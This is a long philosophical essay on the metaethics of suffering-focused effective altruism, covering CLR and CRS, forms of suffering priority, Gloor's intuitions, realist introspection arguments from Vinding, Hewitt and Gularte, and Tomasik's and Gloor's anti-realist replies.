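# The metaethics of suffering-focused effective altruism and its priority on risks of astronomical suffering

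## Suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and the metaethical question

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give foremost priority to preventing suffering, usually severe suffering. Some people who hold these views belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of them work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. They broadly agree that preventing agony matters more than creating happiness, but they disagree about what makes this true, or whether anything does. These are questions of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

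### The people and their organisations

According to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Brian Tomasik published a collection of essays online in June 2006 about utilitarianism (roughly, the view that we should bring about the greatest balance of happiness over suffering), and two years later it became "Essays on Reducing Suffering". After four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on how to reduce suffering in the long-run future, in July 2013.

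In *Our Mission*, the page explaining the institute's purpose, Lukas Gloor argued that a dystopia can arise without villains. People's attitudes to animals have improved a great deal since medieval crowds watched animals being tortured for amusement, yet people now harm far more animals because cheaper farming methods, through supply and demand, led to more animals being farmed. He feared that space travel, and perhaps superhuman AI, would lead to something like factory farming on a larger scale.

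In March 2020 the institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR (2020) explained that the old name had come to seem "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, and that British law protects the word "institute", which mattered after a move to London. The staff also kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics tend to associate the word with charity work on present-day causes. According to its *About us* page, CLR has been an independent British charity since the end of 2021, and its stated goal is now to address worst-case risks from advanced AI. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two lines of research, one on the character traits that AI models pick up in training and one on ways for AI systems to bargain without leaving any party worse off.

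Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in the same year that CLR was renamed, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry. CRS states its values more bluntly than CLR, saying on its *About us* page that suffering matters equally no matter who experiences it or when. Since CRS expects most sentient beings to live in the far future, it focuses on that period, and above all on s-risks. Baumann, a former quantitative trader, wrote a book on the subject, *Avoiding the Worst*. The philosopher Simon Knutsson writes for CRS part-time and Tomasik advises it, according to its *Team* page. These writers form a small circle, so a thesis that appears in five of their texts does not have five independent endorsements.

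### Weak, lexical and negative utilitarian forms

Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, concede that the difference between suffering-focused views and other views is a matter of degree. Three forms of suffering-focused view come up often, and some notation helps distinguish them. Let $H$ be the total happiness in an outcome and $S$ the total suffering, and assume that both fit on one scale, which is a large assumption. A classical utilitarian ranks outcomes by $H - S$.

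Someone who gives suffering *weak* priority ranks outcomes by something like $H - kS$, where $H$ is total happiness, $S$ is total suffering and $k$ is greater than 1. If $k$ is 100, it takes more than 100 units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering, but enough happiness can always outweigh the suffering.

Giving severe suffering *lexical* priority means comparing outcomes first by their severe suffering and considering anything else only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only if their first letters match. No amount of other goods can then outweigh severe suffering.

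A *negative utilitarian* of the strong kind drops $H$ altogether and ranks by $-S$. The best outcome is simply the one with the least suffering in it. (Negative preference utilitarians put frustrated preferences in the place of suffering.)

An objection that Knutsson and Vinding quote from the philosopher Thomas Hurka shows how much the choice between the three forms matters. In his example, we can create either a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache, or nothing. Negative utilitarians must choose nothing, which Hurka calls "absurd". The strong form does imply this, because a toothache is more suffering than none. Under weak priority, however, the ecstasy outweighs the toothache at any reasonable value of $k$. Under lexical priority, a toothache is not severe, so the two options tie on severe suffering and the happiness decides. If the toothache were instead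 a week of torture, weak priority would still favour creating the world if the happiness were great enough, but lexical priority would forbid it. The lexical view therefore needs a threshold for severe suffering. A pain just above the threshold outweighs any quantity of happiness, while a pain just below it does not, and it is hard to say why so small a difference should matter so much.

CLR's published values fall on the weak side. CLR says that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed" by happiness, which allows that it might be outweighed. Knutsson and Vinding take the lexical side. They think preventing severe suffering is always more important than creating anything with positive *final value*, meaning value for its own sake. They doubt that anything has such value. They picture empty space and find nothing missing from it, and they describe lives as flawed or flawless, with nothing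 above flawless. They also say their case does not depend on this doubt, which is wise, because far more people will grant that torture is terrible than that joy has no value of its own. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding defends a narrower principle, that we should prioritize the interests of those who are, or will be, in extreme suffering.

Giving priority to suffering does not require utilitarianism. Knutsson and Vinding cite Ohlsson (1979), who proposed an absolute prohibition on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when doing so would result in someone else's death, degradation or unbearable suffering. Other writers combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy, or apply the priority only to politics and leave people freer in private life. Some main strands of Buddhist ethics also give suffering special priority.

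### Gloor's four intuitions

Gloor (2016), in *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, offered four intuitions as reasons to accept that suffering and happiness differ in this way. He used "intuitions" to mean the points on which a moral view has to rest, not hunches, and he did not expect every reader to share all four.

One idea behind suffering-focused ethics is that making existing beings happy matters more than creating new happy ones. Gloor imagines a traveller who could help the 1,000 miserable inhabitants of one planet or create a million happy lives on another, empty planet. Many people would go to the miserable planet first. Antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference at all, rests on the same idea.

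Another is that nothing can counterbalance torture-level suffering. The test case is a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual world. Gloor admits that some people would choose the torture and the bliss. He replies that they are choosing for themselves, partly out of their own cravings and taste for adventure, and that this doesn't justify imposing the same choice on others. A bather will gladly cross hot sand for a swim, but Gloor asks whether anyone would run a computer that creates some isolated moments of burning feet and many isolated moments of swimming, with no memory connecting them, since it is much less clear what would make that "worth it".

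The third intuition is that happiness consists in the absence of suffering. On this view, a mind free of cravings lacks nothing, and pleasure matters because it drives cravings out. In the accompanying thought experiment, a temple is about to collapse on 1,000 contented, meditating monks, and pressing a button would fill their last ten minutes with euphoria. Pressing it seems nice but not urgent, whereas nobody would be as relaxed about turning the mild pain of 1,000 people into agony.

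The last is that other values have diminishing returns. Most people would rather keep a civilisation of ten billion perfectly happy people than make it a billion times larger if every life would then contain real suffering. They seem to care less about extra happiness as the total grows, while each additional being that suffers seems as bad as the one before. Gloor grants that it is difficult to build this into a theory without making choices that look arbitrary.

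These four considerations do not support a single view. The torture case points towards lexical priority. Diminishing returns support at most a weak priority, and only once there is already a lot of happiness. The example of the monks counts against the value of extra pleasure for people who are already content, but it leaves open whether lifting someone out of boredom is worth much. A reader can accept any one of these considerations and still disagree with most suffering-focused writers about what to do.

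### What counts as an s-risk

In a short introduction to its work, the Center for Reducing Suffering describes s-risks as scenarios in which future suffering occurs on an astronomical scale. On its own site, it refers to astronomical amounts of *intense* suffering, which is slightly stricter. Neither definition mentions happiness, so a galaxy of mostly happy people with a tormented minority of trillions would qualify, while an empty galaxy would not.

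So the definition is neutral between moral views. A classical utilitarian can agree that s-risks are terrible, and CRS relies on this when it says that virtually everyone wants to avoid such outcomes. People disagree about how s-risks should rank against, say, human extinction, and that depends partly on values and partly on estimates of how likely and how preventable the bad outcomes are.

### Three questions about a man in agony

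A man in agony from a kidney stone raises three kinds of ethical question. *Axiology*, the theory of which outcomes are better or worse than others, covers whether his pain makes the world worse and whether enough joy elsewhere could make up for it. *Normative ethics* covers what a passer-by should do for him and whether she may break into a pharmacy to get painkillers. *Metaethics* concerns what, if anything, makes her sentence true when she says "his agony is bad".

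Knutsson and Vinding use the gap between axiology and normative ethics to answer a common charge, that suffering-focused views recommend destroying the world. Even if there are no goods, only bads, it does not follow that destruction is permissible, because one can hold that it is wrong, or that it is bad for the beings who perish. This reply works for people with several moral principles, but not for a strong negative utilitarian, who decides what to do by $-S$ alone and has to argue instead about what an attempt at destruction would actually lead to.

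The metaethical question is separate from both suffering-focused ethics and the priority on s-risks. Two doctors can agree that a patient's agony is bad and matters more than any pleasure on the ward, and treat him the same way, yet disagree about what they are doing when they call it bad.

*Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this view, a man's agony would be bad even if every onlooker approved of it. *Moral anti-realists* deny this in different ways. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts of the realist's kind, but that none of them is true. Expressivists think that "his agony is bad" expresses an attitude, much as "ouch" does, and so is neither true nor false. *Subjectivists* think that moral claims depend on the attitudes or goals of the person making them, so "his agony is bad" means something like "his agony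 is bad given what I care about", which can be true.

Philosophers use "realist" and "anti-realist" in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* entry quotes Crispin Wright's remark that a philosopher who declares herself a realist has done little more than "clear her throat". Subjectivists would count as realists on a loose definition, which requires only that some moral claims be literally true. A stricter definition also requires that their truth not depend on what the speaker wants, which makes subjectivists anti-realists. The stricter definition is more useful for a dispute about whether suffering would matter if nobody cared.

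### "Intrinsic" and "objective"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating the intrinsic/instrumental distinction with the objective/attitude-dependent one. A thing is intrinsically bad if it is bad in itself, and instrumentally bad if it is bad because of its effects. Its badness is objective if it holds whatever the person judging thinks or wants, and attitude-dependent if it depends on somebody's caring. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four possible combinations, all of them consistent with the case of the man with the kidney stone.

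| | Objective | Attitude-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | His agony is bad in itself, whatever anyone judging it wants. | Someone disvalues his agony for its own sake, and its badness rests on that. |
| **Instrumental** | His agony keeps him from feeding his daughter, and her hunger is bad whatever anyone judging it wants. | His agony keeps him from feeding his daughter, and her hunger is bad because someone cares about it. |

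The attitudes in the right-hand column are those of the person making the judgment. The man's own desperate wish for the pain to stop may be part of what agony is, and a realist can accept this without conceding any part of realism.

The two distinctions are easy to confuse. Gloor suggests that happiness may not be intrinsically valuable, but instead instrumentally valuable or "contingently valuable depending on a person valuing" it in their life goals. But if a person values happiness for its own sake, her happiness is valuable in itself and also valuable because she cares about it, which puts it in the top right-hand cell. Gloor's contrast works only if "intrinsically" is also taken to mean "objectively".

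A moral realist can readily say that suffering is bad in itself, and Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) devotes a chapter to a realist case for minimising extreme suffering. Tomasik's position is harder to classify. In *Moral realism vs. anti-realism*, a thread on an old utilitarian message board, he called himself a "non-realist" and described moral statements as expressions of the speaker's emotions. These two short sentences are clear, but they are thin evidence of a worked-out theory. In *Is my suffering focus a bias*, he gives as his strongest motivation that extreme suffering "seems just horrible in a way that positive goods can't compare to". He calls this a feeling, which fits expressivism, but the feeling is about the suffering rather than its effects, and apparently not about Tomasik himself. Gloor's essay raises the same problem. He argues that happiness cannot make up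 for torture, then ends by saying that choosing values comes down to finding the principles "we care about the most". If agony is bad only because people like Tomasik and Gloor mind it, it is unclear in what sense it is bad in itself.

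## The realist position: suffering is bad as a matter of fact

Realists about suffering avoid this puzzle. They hold that agony is bad in itself, and that people like Tomasik and Gloor mind it because it is bad. Vinding's chapter "A Moral Realist Case for Minimizing Extreme Suffering" rests on two premises. The first is that suffering is intrinsically bad and carries normative force, meaning that it gives reasons to act whatever anyone's aims are. The second is that extreme suffering carries more of this force than anything else. He presents the view as a hypothesis open to correction.

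Sharon Hewitt Rawlette (then Sharon Hewitt) defends something close to the first premise in her doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008). She arrives at classical utilitarianism, so she and Vinding largely agree about what makes suffering bad but disagree about how much it matters compared with happiness.

Vinding thinks the dispute has practical consequences. He asks what, if values are subjective, would stop people from swapping theirs as soon as they become inconvenient. He cites an experiment by Young and Durwin (2013), in which people primed with moral realism were twice as likely to donate to charity as people primed with anti-realism. The effect of a brief prompt is weak evidence about the effects of a lifelong belief, and a useful belief can still be false. Vinding agrees that usefulness is not his reason for being a realist.

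### The argument from introspection

The argument comes in several versions, but the steps are roughly these:

1. A person who suffers is directly aware of how her experience feels.
2. Part of how it feels is that it is bad, that it ought not to be happening.
3. She can be wrong about what caused the experience, but about how it feels she has evidence as good as any she will ever have.
4. So her experience is bad.
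5. It would still be bad if she, or everyone else, judged otherwise.
6. So there is at least one fact about value that does not depend on anyone's judgement.

Step 3 goes back to Descartes, who imagined a demon that deceives him about everything. Such a demon could make a woman believe falsely that she had burned her hand on a stove, but according to the essay *On the Intrinsic Badness of Suffering*, it could not make her wrong about feeling as if she had burned it. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things* makes the same point with a painting. A viewer may be wrong that the painting is red or valuable, but she cannot be wrong that she is seeing red or that her pleasure in it feels good.

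Nobody can prove step 2 to a person who does not find it in her own experience, as Vinding acknowledges. He compares asking for a proof with asking for a proof that red is a colour. Sprigge (2000) suggested that if every idea derives from some experience, as Hume held, then our ideas of intrinsic good and bad derive from pleasure and pain. Hewitt likewise thinks we learn what badness is by feeling bad, which makes it a conceptual truth that such feelings are bad. According to the later *Precis of The Feeling of Value*, creatures without such feelings might still avoid things, but they would have no idea what it would be like for something to justify avoiding it.

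G. E. Moore's open question argument is the usual objection to such definitions. If "good" meant "pleasant", it would be silly to ask whether a pleasant thing is good, yet the question seems sensible. Hewitt replies that we are often asking whether a pleasure is good once we count its consequences, which no definition can settle. She adds that we also confuse a pleasure with our feelings about it, so someone who thinks a bully's enjoyment is bad in itself may be noticing their own disgust.

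Another possible objection is Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is". Vinding answers that the gap exists only if no state of the world has an "ought" built into it, and he thinks suffering does. He compares people who deny this to people who believe in lines but not in vectors, which have a direction. This doesn't refute Hume, because Vinding's starting point already contains an "ought", but Vinding claims to experience the badness of suffering rather than derive it.

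Suffering exists only in minds, which can make step 5 seem odd, but Hewitt distinguishes depending on a mind from depending on a judgement. For example, two people might see a couple with many children. One approves of large families and feels delight, while the other disapproves and feels dismay. Their opinions explain their feelings, but the dismay is unpleasant for whoever has it, and no change of opinion could make that same feeling pleasant.

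### Pain that no longer matters to the patient

The philosopher Korsgaard, whom Hewitt discusses at length, argues that our reaction to pain is what makes it bad. She points out that pain is less horrible if you can stop fighting it, which is why it helps to lie down or take a tranquilliser. The sensations don't change, so they can't have been what was bad.

Medical evidence seems to support Korsgaard. Patients on morphine report that their pain is still there but they no longer care about it, and doctors have seen the same after lobotomies. Hewitt takes these cases as evidence for her own view that ordinary pain combines a bodily sensation, such as burning or throbbing, with a felt badness. On this view, morphine takes away the felt badness and leaves the sensation. If so, Korsgaard is right that the sensation isn't bad in itself, but the reaction she describes is also a feeling, and that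 feeling is what's bad.

This also answers a dilemma posed by Sharon Street, one of Hewitt's supervisors. Suppose somebody comes to enjoy a stinging sensation. Street says a realist must either insist that the sensation is still bad, which is hard to believe, or admit that its badness depended on the person's attitude all along. Hewitt can say that the sting is harmless without the felt badness, and that the felt badness is bad whatever attitude anyone takes to it.

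A critic may say that morphine removes only an urge to get away, and that there was never an extra feeling. Hewitt points to people with severed spinal cords, whose legs pull back from a harmful stimulus although they report no pain. She also describes a patient who smiled and laughed while a researcher stimulated her brain, but one day became angry and said that she did not enjoy it at all. Newborn babies can't plan an escape, but we think they feel pain. These cases separate felt badness from outward behaviour but not from every inner urge to make the experience stop, and Hewitt admits that they aren't conclusive.

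An anti-realist can also grant that aversion has a feel, but call it merely the feel of *taking* something to be bad, which might be as mistaken as any other judgement. Hewitt replies that some bad feelings are not about anything. Electrical stimulation of the temporal lobes has produced dread in patients who could not say what they dreaded. Such cases are also awkward for *How much does suffering matter*, which argues that negative emotions have limited moral significance because their main role is to indicate how much other goods matter. Dread without an object does not indicate this, but it is still awful, and worth stopping for its own sake even if one calls it a false alarm.

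### From my suffering to anyone's

Even if all this is right, realism supports an ethics of reducing suffering only if one person's pain also gives other people a reason to reduce it. Suppose a man in a dentist's waiting room has a toothache that is bad as a matter of fact. The receptionist could agree that it is bad for him but reply that it is no concern of hers.

Vinding first says that the badness exists in the man's mind whether or not she can feel it, so it is as much a fact about her world as about his. He quotes the philosopher David Pearce: "One's own epistemological limitations don't deserve elevation into a metaphysical principle of Nature." Vinding adds that counting a property in one mind and ignoring the same property in another is inconsistent, like saying that two plus two makes four for me but not for you. In a separate essay, *A convergence of moral motivations*, he treats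 consistency as a motive in its own right for helping others, which works even where compassion does not.

The receptionist can consistently hold, however, that everyone has a reason to end their own pain but no reason to end anyone else's, because that rule treats all people alike. The arithmetic comparison works against her only if what she feels in her own toothaches is badness as such, whereas she thinks it is badness for her. So consistency can't settle the matter until we know which she feels.

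Hewitt appeals to introspection. When we are in pain, she says, we feel that anyone who could help ought to, other things being equal. She thinks the bare feeling contains no reference to any particular person or action, only a degree of "ought-not-to-be-ness". Actions get their value from whether they prevent it, so two people who are equally able to prevent it have equal reason to do so. Rachels (1998) similarly concludes that I have as much basic reason to promote your hedonic well-being as mine. But if the feeling contains no reference to the sufferer, it contains no reference to other people either, so it does not by itself show that they have reason to prevent the pain. Hewitt concedes that people may introspect differently here, perhaps under the influence of theories they already hold.

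Both Hewitt and Vinding therefore bring in personal identity. Vinding says that when John acts to end his agony, he helps himself a moment later, when his state of mind is distinct from his present one. If John's agony gives him a reason to help that later state, Vinding asks, why doesn't it give him the same reason to help equally distinct states in other minds? Hewitt borrows Derek Parfit's case of surgeons replacing more and more of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's. There is no exact point at which the patient would stop being Parfit, so there is no exact point at which the patient's future pain could stop being Parfit's concern. Hewitt also rejects the view that his reason to care fades gradually as the resemblance fades, which she thinks is as arbitrary as caring more about a future self whose shirt matches yours.

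The shirt comparison is unfair because memories, plans and attachments, unlike shirts, are a large part of what people mean by "me". Besides, a person who learned that her future self was little more than a stranger might conclude that she had less reason to save for old age, rather than more reason to help strangers. Vinding acknowledges that Korsgaard thinks we couldn't make sense of ethics if we saw ourselves purely as strings of separate moments.

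Bernard Williams raised a different difficulty. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what she already cares about, could lead her to do it. Hewitt answers that she has a reason in another sense if things would be better if she acted. That makes the realist's claim clear enough, but it may not move someone who knows all about others' pain and cares nothing about it.

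### The sadist who understands everything

Gularte (2023), in *Suffering is bad*, argues that such a person would not fully understand what she knows about. The test case is an idealised Caligula, after the Roman emperor with a reputation for sadism. This Caligula understands exactly how his victims feel, and that is what he enjoys. If he is making no mistake, it is hard to see what the objective badness of their suffering could amount to. Two claims are meant to rule him out:

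- To understand fully that someone else is having an experience, you have to represent that very experience by means of an experience of your own, such as a vivid memory or an imagined feeling.
- If you represent an experience in this way as suffering, you cannot form any attitude to it for its own sake except being against it.

The first claim builds on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a colour scientist who has lived in a grey environment and one day sees a blue sky. If she returns to the grey and forgets how the sky looked, she understands blue less well than she did outside, and a vivid memory restores her understanding. Gularte extends this to understanding other people's experiences. In his example, the biblical Job is eating a mealy apple while two friends think about him. Eliphaz recalls the texture and tells himself in words that Job is having an experience like that. Bildad uses the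 recalled texture itself to represent what is going on in Job's mouth, much as readers of a gripping biography imagine living through its events. Gularte thinks Bildad comes much closer than Eliphaz does to grasping that somebody else is really there, having the experience.

The second claim depends on what happens when we feel good about our own suffering. Every experience of suffering has some overall degree of unpleasantness. To value the experience for its own sake, a person would have to be able to feel good about it while facing it just as it is. But feeling good about it makes the whole experience less unpleasant, so she would then be valuing a milder experience than the one she started with. Indifference also makes the experience milder, but opposition does not, because aversion to the experience is already part of suffering.

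The same applies to Caligula. To understand his victim's agony, he has to hold it in mind at full strength, but his delight weakens his sense of it. By the time he is gloating, he no longer has in mind what the victim is going through.

To reach realism, Gularte needs a further principle, that something is objectively bad if everyone who fully understood it would be disposed to oppose it for its own sake. Gularte offers no serious argument for this principle, but notes that many sceptics already accept something like it and deny that anything is objectively bad because they think nothing could meet this condition. If the argument works, they lose that reason for their scepticism, and the receptionist's indifference to the man's toothache is a failure of understanding. That charge would not apply if she formed no attitude to his pain at all. The argument also would not settle what anyone should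 do about suffering, or whether criminals deserve some of it.

The argument depends heavily on what "fully" means. Suppose Caligula imagines his victim's agony perfectly, recoils from it, stops imagining it and then laughs. Gularte has to say he stopped understanding the agony when he stopped imagining it. Many people would say he still knows very well what he is laughing at, since he felt it a moment ago. Gularte says this premise probably most needs further support and treats the conclusion as conditional on it.

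### Why realism alone gives suffering no priority

These realist arguments do not put suffering ahead of happiness. Introspection is as good evidence that a warm bath feels good as it is that a burn feels bad. Gularte suggests that happiness may fit the same pattern as suffering, for strictly parallel reasons. Hewitt holds that goodness and badness are both felt qualities, and she includes both in her utilitarian sum. She argues that value is a concrete thing in the world, so it adds up in the way that sheep and pencils do. Rachels holds that the pleasure a person would feel is a reason to create her, which Gloor's example of the traveller between two planets was meant to make us doubt.

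Hewitt rejects the rule that no amount of pleasure can outweigh suffering above a certain intensity. The rule would need support from some fact besides the goodness and badness of experiences, and she can't find one. A realist who adopts it anyway because it seems right is relying on intuition instead of facts. This argument is uncomfortable for suffering-focused realists because their own standards require the rule to rest on facts.

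Vinding derives the priority from his second premise, which he admits is the harder one to establish. He imagines the greatest scientists who will ever live working in one room on knowledge that will never have any practical use, while a person in the next room burns alive for as long as they continue. Surely we should stop the scientists at once. But useless knowledge is easy to outweigh. A classical utilitarian would want to put a million people in bliss in the first room, and in that case Vinding relies on the intuitions about happiness and suffering from his earlier chapters, the kind of support Hewitt rules out.

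He does better when he argues from the experiences themselves. Suffering can be too extreme to bear, he says, while happiness cannot be too extreme in a similar way. A person in agony finds it overwhelmingly important that the agony end, whereas a person in ecstasy is not tempted to claim that her ecstasy takes priority over everything else. Pain may simply hold attention more strongly than pleasure does, which would be a fact about attention and not about value. The case of Dax Cowart is harder to dismiss in this way. A propane explosion burned two thirds of his skin in 1973, and doctors treated him for fourteen months while he begged to die. He later became a lawyer, married and described his life as happy, yet he still wished that he had been killed rather than treated. He made that judgment calmly, years afterwards, though he is only one man and other survivors may judge differently.

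Vinding also has answers to the problem of where the threshold for extreme suffering lies. He suggests that one natural threshold is the point where suffering becomes impossible to consent to, however hard one tries. The severity of suffering might also jump there, much as a spring stretched slightly too far breaks and stops pulling. A tiny change in the stimulus could then produce a huge change in how bad the suffering feels, so the moral difference would no longer depend on a small difference in pain. That would solve the problem, but his support for it includes a speculative theory that states of consciousness correspond to standing waves in the brain. He also proposes that pains of nearly equal severity may not be rankable at all, so that the priority applies only between clearly different ones, such as torture and a headache. This proposal doesn't need the standing-wave theory, but it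 leaves a wide range of cases undecided.

### How much introspection can establish

Gloor rejects the attempt to derive moral realism from introspection, mainly because he thinks too little follows from introspection. He grants that pleasure is good and suffering is bad in some sense. The uncontroversial claim about pleasure, he says, is that it is always unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that we often come to desire it. Hedonist realists need a far more specific claim, that more pleasure is always better and that anyone who fails to value some pleasure is making a mistake. That is a claim about how to act in every part of life, and nobody can learn it from how a pleasure feels. Gloor suspects that people who think they can are projecting their own attitudes onto the experience and assuming that everyone else shares them.

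He offers himself as a counterexample. If only his own life were at stake, he would prefer a short, easy life to millions of years of happiness that required hard work. He also imagines two lovers who have searched for each other for years and given up hope. They are now a few kilometres apart, each about to enter a machine that will provide a perfect life, including a virtual reunion. Many of us would tell them how close they are, though hedonism gives no reason to if life in the machines would feel at least as good.

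A realist can reply that Gloor is right about how his experiences feel but wrong about what follows from that. Hewitt's theory of such errors is that we mistake the feelings an idea sets off in us for the value of the thing itself, and that we have little practice in examining felt value. But this reply weakens the realist's appeal to introspection, which was supposed to be secure because it concerned only how an experience feels. "More is always better" now looks like one of the inferences that people can get wrong.

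In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith describes the core move of such arguments as linking our access to our own experience with our access to the value of pleasure. But the first does not automatically give us the second. A dizzy person can be certain that the room seems to spin even though it is still. Hewitt's example of objectless dread is the best reply, because the dizzy feeling is about the room, while the dread is not about anything that could turn out to be otherwise. Still, the claim that everyone has a reason to stop the dread is about more than the dread itself.

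Gloor doubts that objective value could make any difference to what people do. He draws on R. M. Hare, who imagined one world with objective values and another in which they had been annihilated, and asked what the difference would be if people went on caring about the same things in both. Hewitt answers that if badness is a felt quality, annihilating it would change what people care about, because agony would no longer feel like agony. Gloor could reply that he suspects there are no such fixed qualities, and that what we call the intrinsic badness of pain is our own built-in tendency to avoid it. That would undercut step 2 of the argument. An evolutionary explanation might undercut it too, since natural selection would have favored making injury feel terrible whether or not anything is objectively bad.

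He also suspects that some people accept hedonism because they are already looking for a morality that everyone could agree on. His example is an argument by the philosopher Neil Sinhababu. It holds that moral disagreement is so widespread that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable, and that introspection about pleasure is the only exception. As Gloor says, this argument helps only if we already assume that there are moral truths to find. His objection does not apply to the six-step argument above, which starts from how suffering feels and makes no such assumption.

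Most of Gloor's examples concern pleasure, and they are less persuasive when applied to pain. If a machine produced nothing but unbearable torture, hardly anyone would say that the experience might be acceptable to a person with other priorities. So Vinding's first premise withstands these objections better than the hedonist's claim about pleasure does. His second premise does not, because even if a person in agony can feel that it is bad, she can't feel that it outweighs every good that anyone will ever have.

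## The subjectivist position: suffering matters because we care about it

For subjectivists, suffering takes priority over happiness for a person if, after thinking it over, she cares more about preventing suffering than about promoting happiness. Tomasik and Gloor both defend something like this, though Tomasik often sounds more like an expressivist and Gloor mixes subjectivism with error theory.

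### Tomasik's two arguments against moral facts

Tomasik's essay *CEV* criticizes the proposal that a superintelligence should do what humans would want on reflection. In it, he argues that a separate realm of ethical truths would violate Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things than we need to explain what we observe. He also asks why we would care what those truths were, even if they existed.

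The razor argument depends on explaining moral beliefs without appealing to moral facts. Tomasik sketches such an explanation in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013). Norms of fair play helped tribes cooperate. People who felt that the norms were objectively right followed them even when they thought nobody was watching, so they did better when somebody was. He admits that much of this is a just-so story. But if something like it is correct, people would believe in moral facts whether or not there were any.

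This argument works best against *non-naturalists*, realists who think that no description in other terms can capture what goodness is. They can reply that we don't accept the standards of logic because they explain observations, either. *Can Pascal's Wager Save Morality from Ockham's Razor?* argues that we shouldn't apply the razor to moral facts at all, because any appeal to it is circular, and if we excuse that circularity, we have to excuse a similar one in an argument for moral facts. This objection has some force, since the razor is itself a rule about what we ought to believe. Tomasik could answer that he uses it because he wants accurate beliefs and it has a good record, which doesn't require a realm of norms.

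The razor is much weaker against *naturalists*, who add no separate moral realm because they identify moral facts with ordinary facts about the world. Hewitt's realism is close to this. If badness is a felt quality of pain, anyone who believes in pain already believes in badness. To use the razor against her, Tomasik would have to deny that this quality exists. He may well do so, since he says he came to realise that consciousness is not "an objective metaphysical property". But then the argument is about the philosophy of mind, where he is less sure. In a list of what he calls quick intuitive guesses, he gives 98% to moral anti-realism but only 69% to type-A physicalism, roughly the view that once we have explained what a brain does, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Most of his confidence in anti-realism must therefore come from something other than his view of consciousness.

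In *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, Tomasik says that if someone published the moral truth in a book, he would read it out of interest but go on doing whatever most moved him emotionally. He asks realists to suppose that objective morality commanded only eating live human babies. People who grew up knowing this would probably regard objective morality as an evil to get rid of. So perhaps we value the kindness we expect objective morality to contain, rather than its objectivity.

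A realist can say that the example is impossible, because nothing that commanded this could be the moral truth. Jacy Reese replied to the essay more directly, arguing that the moral truth is by definition what *should* matter to us, so Tomasik's lack of interest in it doesn't show that it doesn't matter. Tomasik concedes the point about definitions but thinks this definition is far from what people ordinarily mean by morality, namely non-selfish reasons for acting. He compares it to insisting that "I have you in my heart" means that the speaker's heart contains a full-scale copy of the other person.

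*Some vaguely clustered opinions on metaethics/metanormativity* objects that anti-realists don't respond as Tomasik does to his book. Many of them change their moral views radically for reasons unrelated to new empirical facts, and they wouldn't be content to say "screw the moral truth" and keep their old views. Tomasik could say that these people have learned more about what they care about. That reply is hard to refute, but his indifference to the book still looks less typical than he suggests.

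The second argument is also much weaker against Hewitt. If the moral truth is that agony is bad, then asking why we should care about that truth is just asking why we should care about agony, and Tomasik already cares about agony. The question is difficult only when the agony is someone else's and the person asking doesn't care, and realists also had trouble with the indifferent receptionist.

### Moral progress by one's own values

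On the message board thread *Moral realism vs. anti-realism*, Tomasik said his main worry about realism was that it can make people complacent. He disagrees with people who expect a sufficiently advanced AI to discover that suffering is objectively wrong and act accordingly. He also disagrees with those who think humanity keeps moving closer to the moral truth and can therefore leave the suffering of wild animals to our descendants.

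Yet Tomasik also wants to "improve the values" of whoever holds power when advanced AI arrives. If no values are true, he can only mean bringing their values closer to his own, and moral progress is always progress by somebody's standard. The abolition of slavery feels like progress as a matter of fact because nearly everyone alive condemns slavery. Tomasik notes that the wrongness of gay marriage once felt like an obvious fact in many cultures, and he expects its rightness to feel just as obvious in a few centuries.

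The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a problem for this account in *Whither Moral Progress?* His character Subhan points out that if you measure progress only against your present views, even a random walk will look like progress. Someone who wanders randomly across a field, and then measures how far each earlier position was from where he now stands, will probably conclude that he was getting closer all along.

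A subjectivist can accept this and still distinguish two kinds of change. Suppose a woman who cares about suffering learns that fish feel pain and stops eating them. She has improved by a standard she already held, and the drunk has nothing comparable. But if her deepest values change, so that she stops caring about suffering and starts caring about national glory, she would have called this decline before the change and would call it progress afterward, and nobody can say which judgment is right.

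Michael Huemer, a realist, argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that values have become steadily more liberal over human history and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. Tomasik doesn't have a full alternative explanation for this trend. He thinks competition eliminates some moralities, such as the Shakers' demand that all believers be celibate, but he doubts that it strongly favours any particular ideology. Still, Huemer's argument would give Vinding little support, because values can become more liberal without putting suffering before happiness.

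### The kinds of realism that Gloor rejects

Gloor's case against realism is much longer than Tomasik's, and he begins by setting most of the debate aside. Philosophers spend a lot of effort on what people mean when they say "murder is wrong". Gloor compares this to discussing whether Noah was a man in the Biblical story when he wants to know whether there is a God. In answer to the question *Why should we care whether or not moral realism is true?*, he says that some versions of realism hardly matter in practice, while others would "change the game" for people who now reject them, and he argues only against the second kind.

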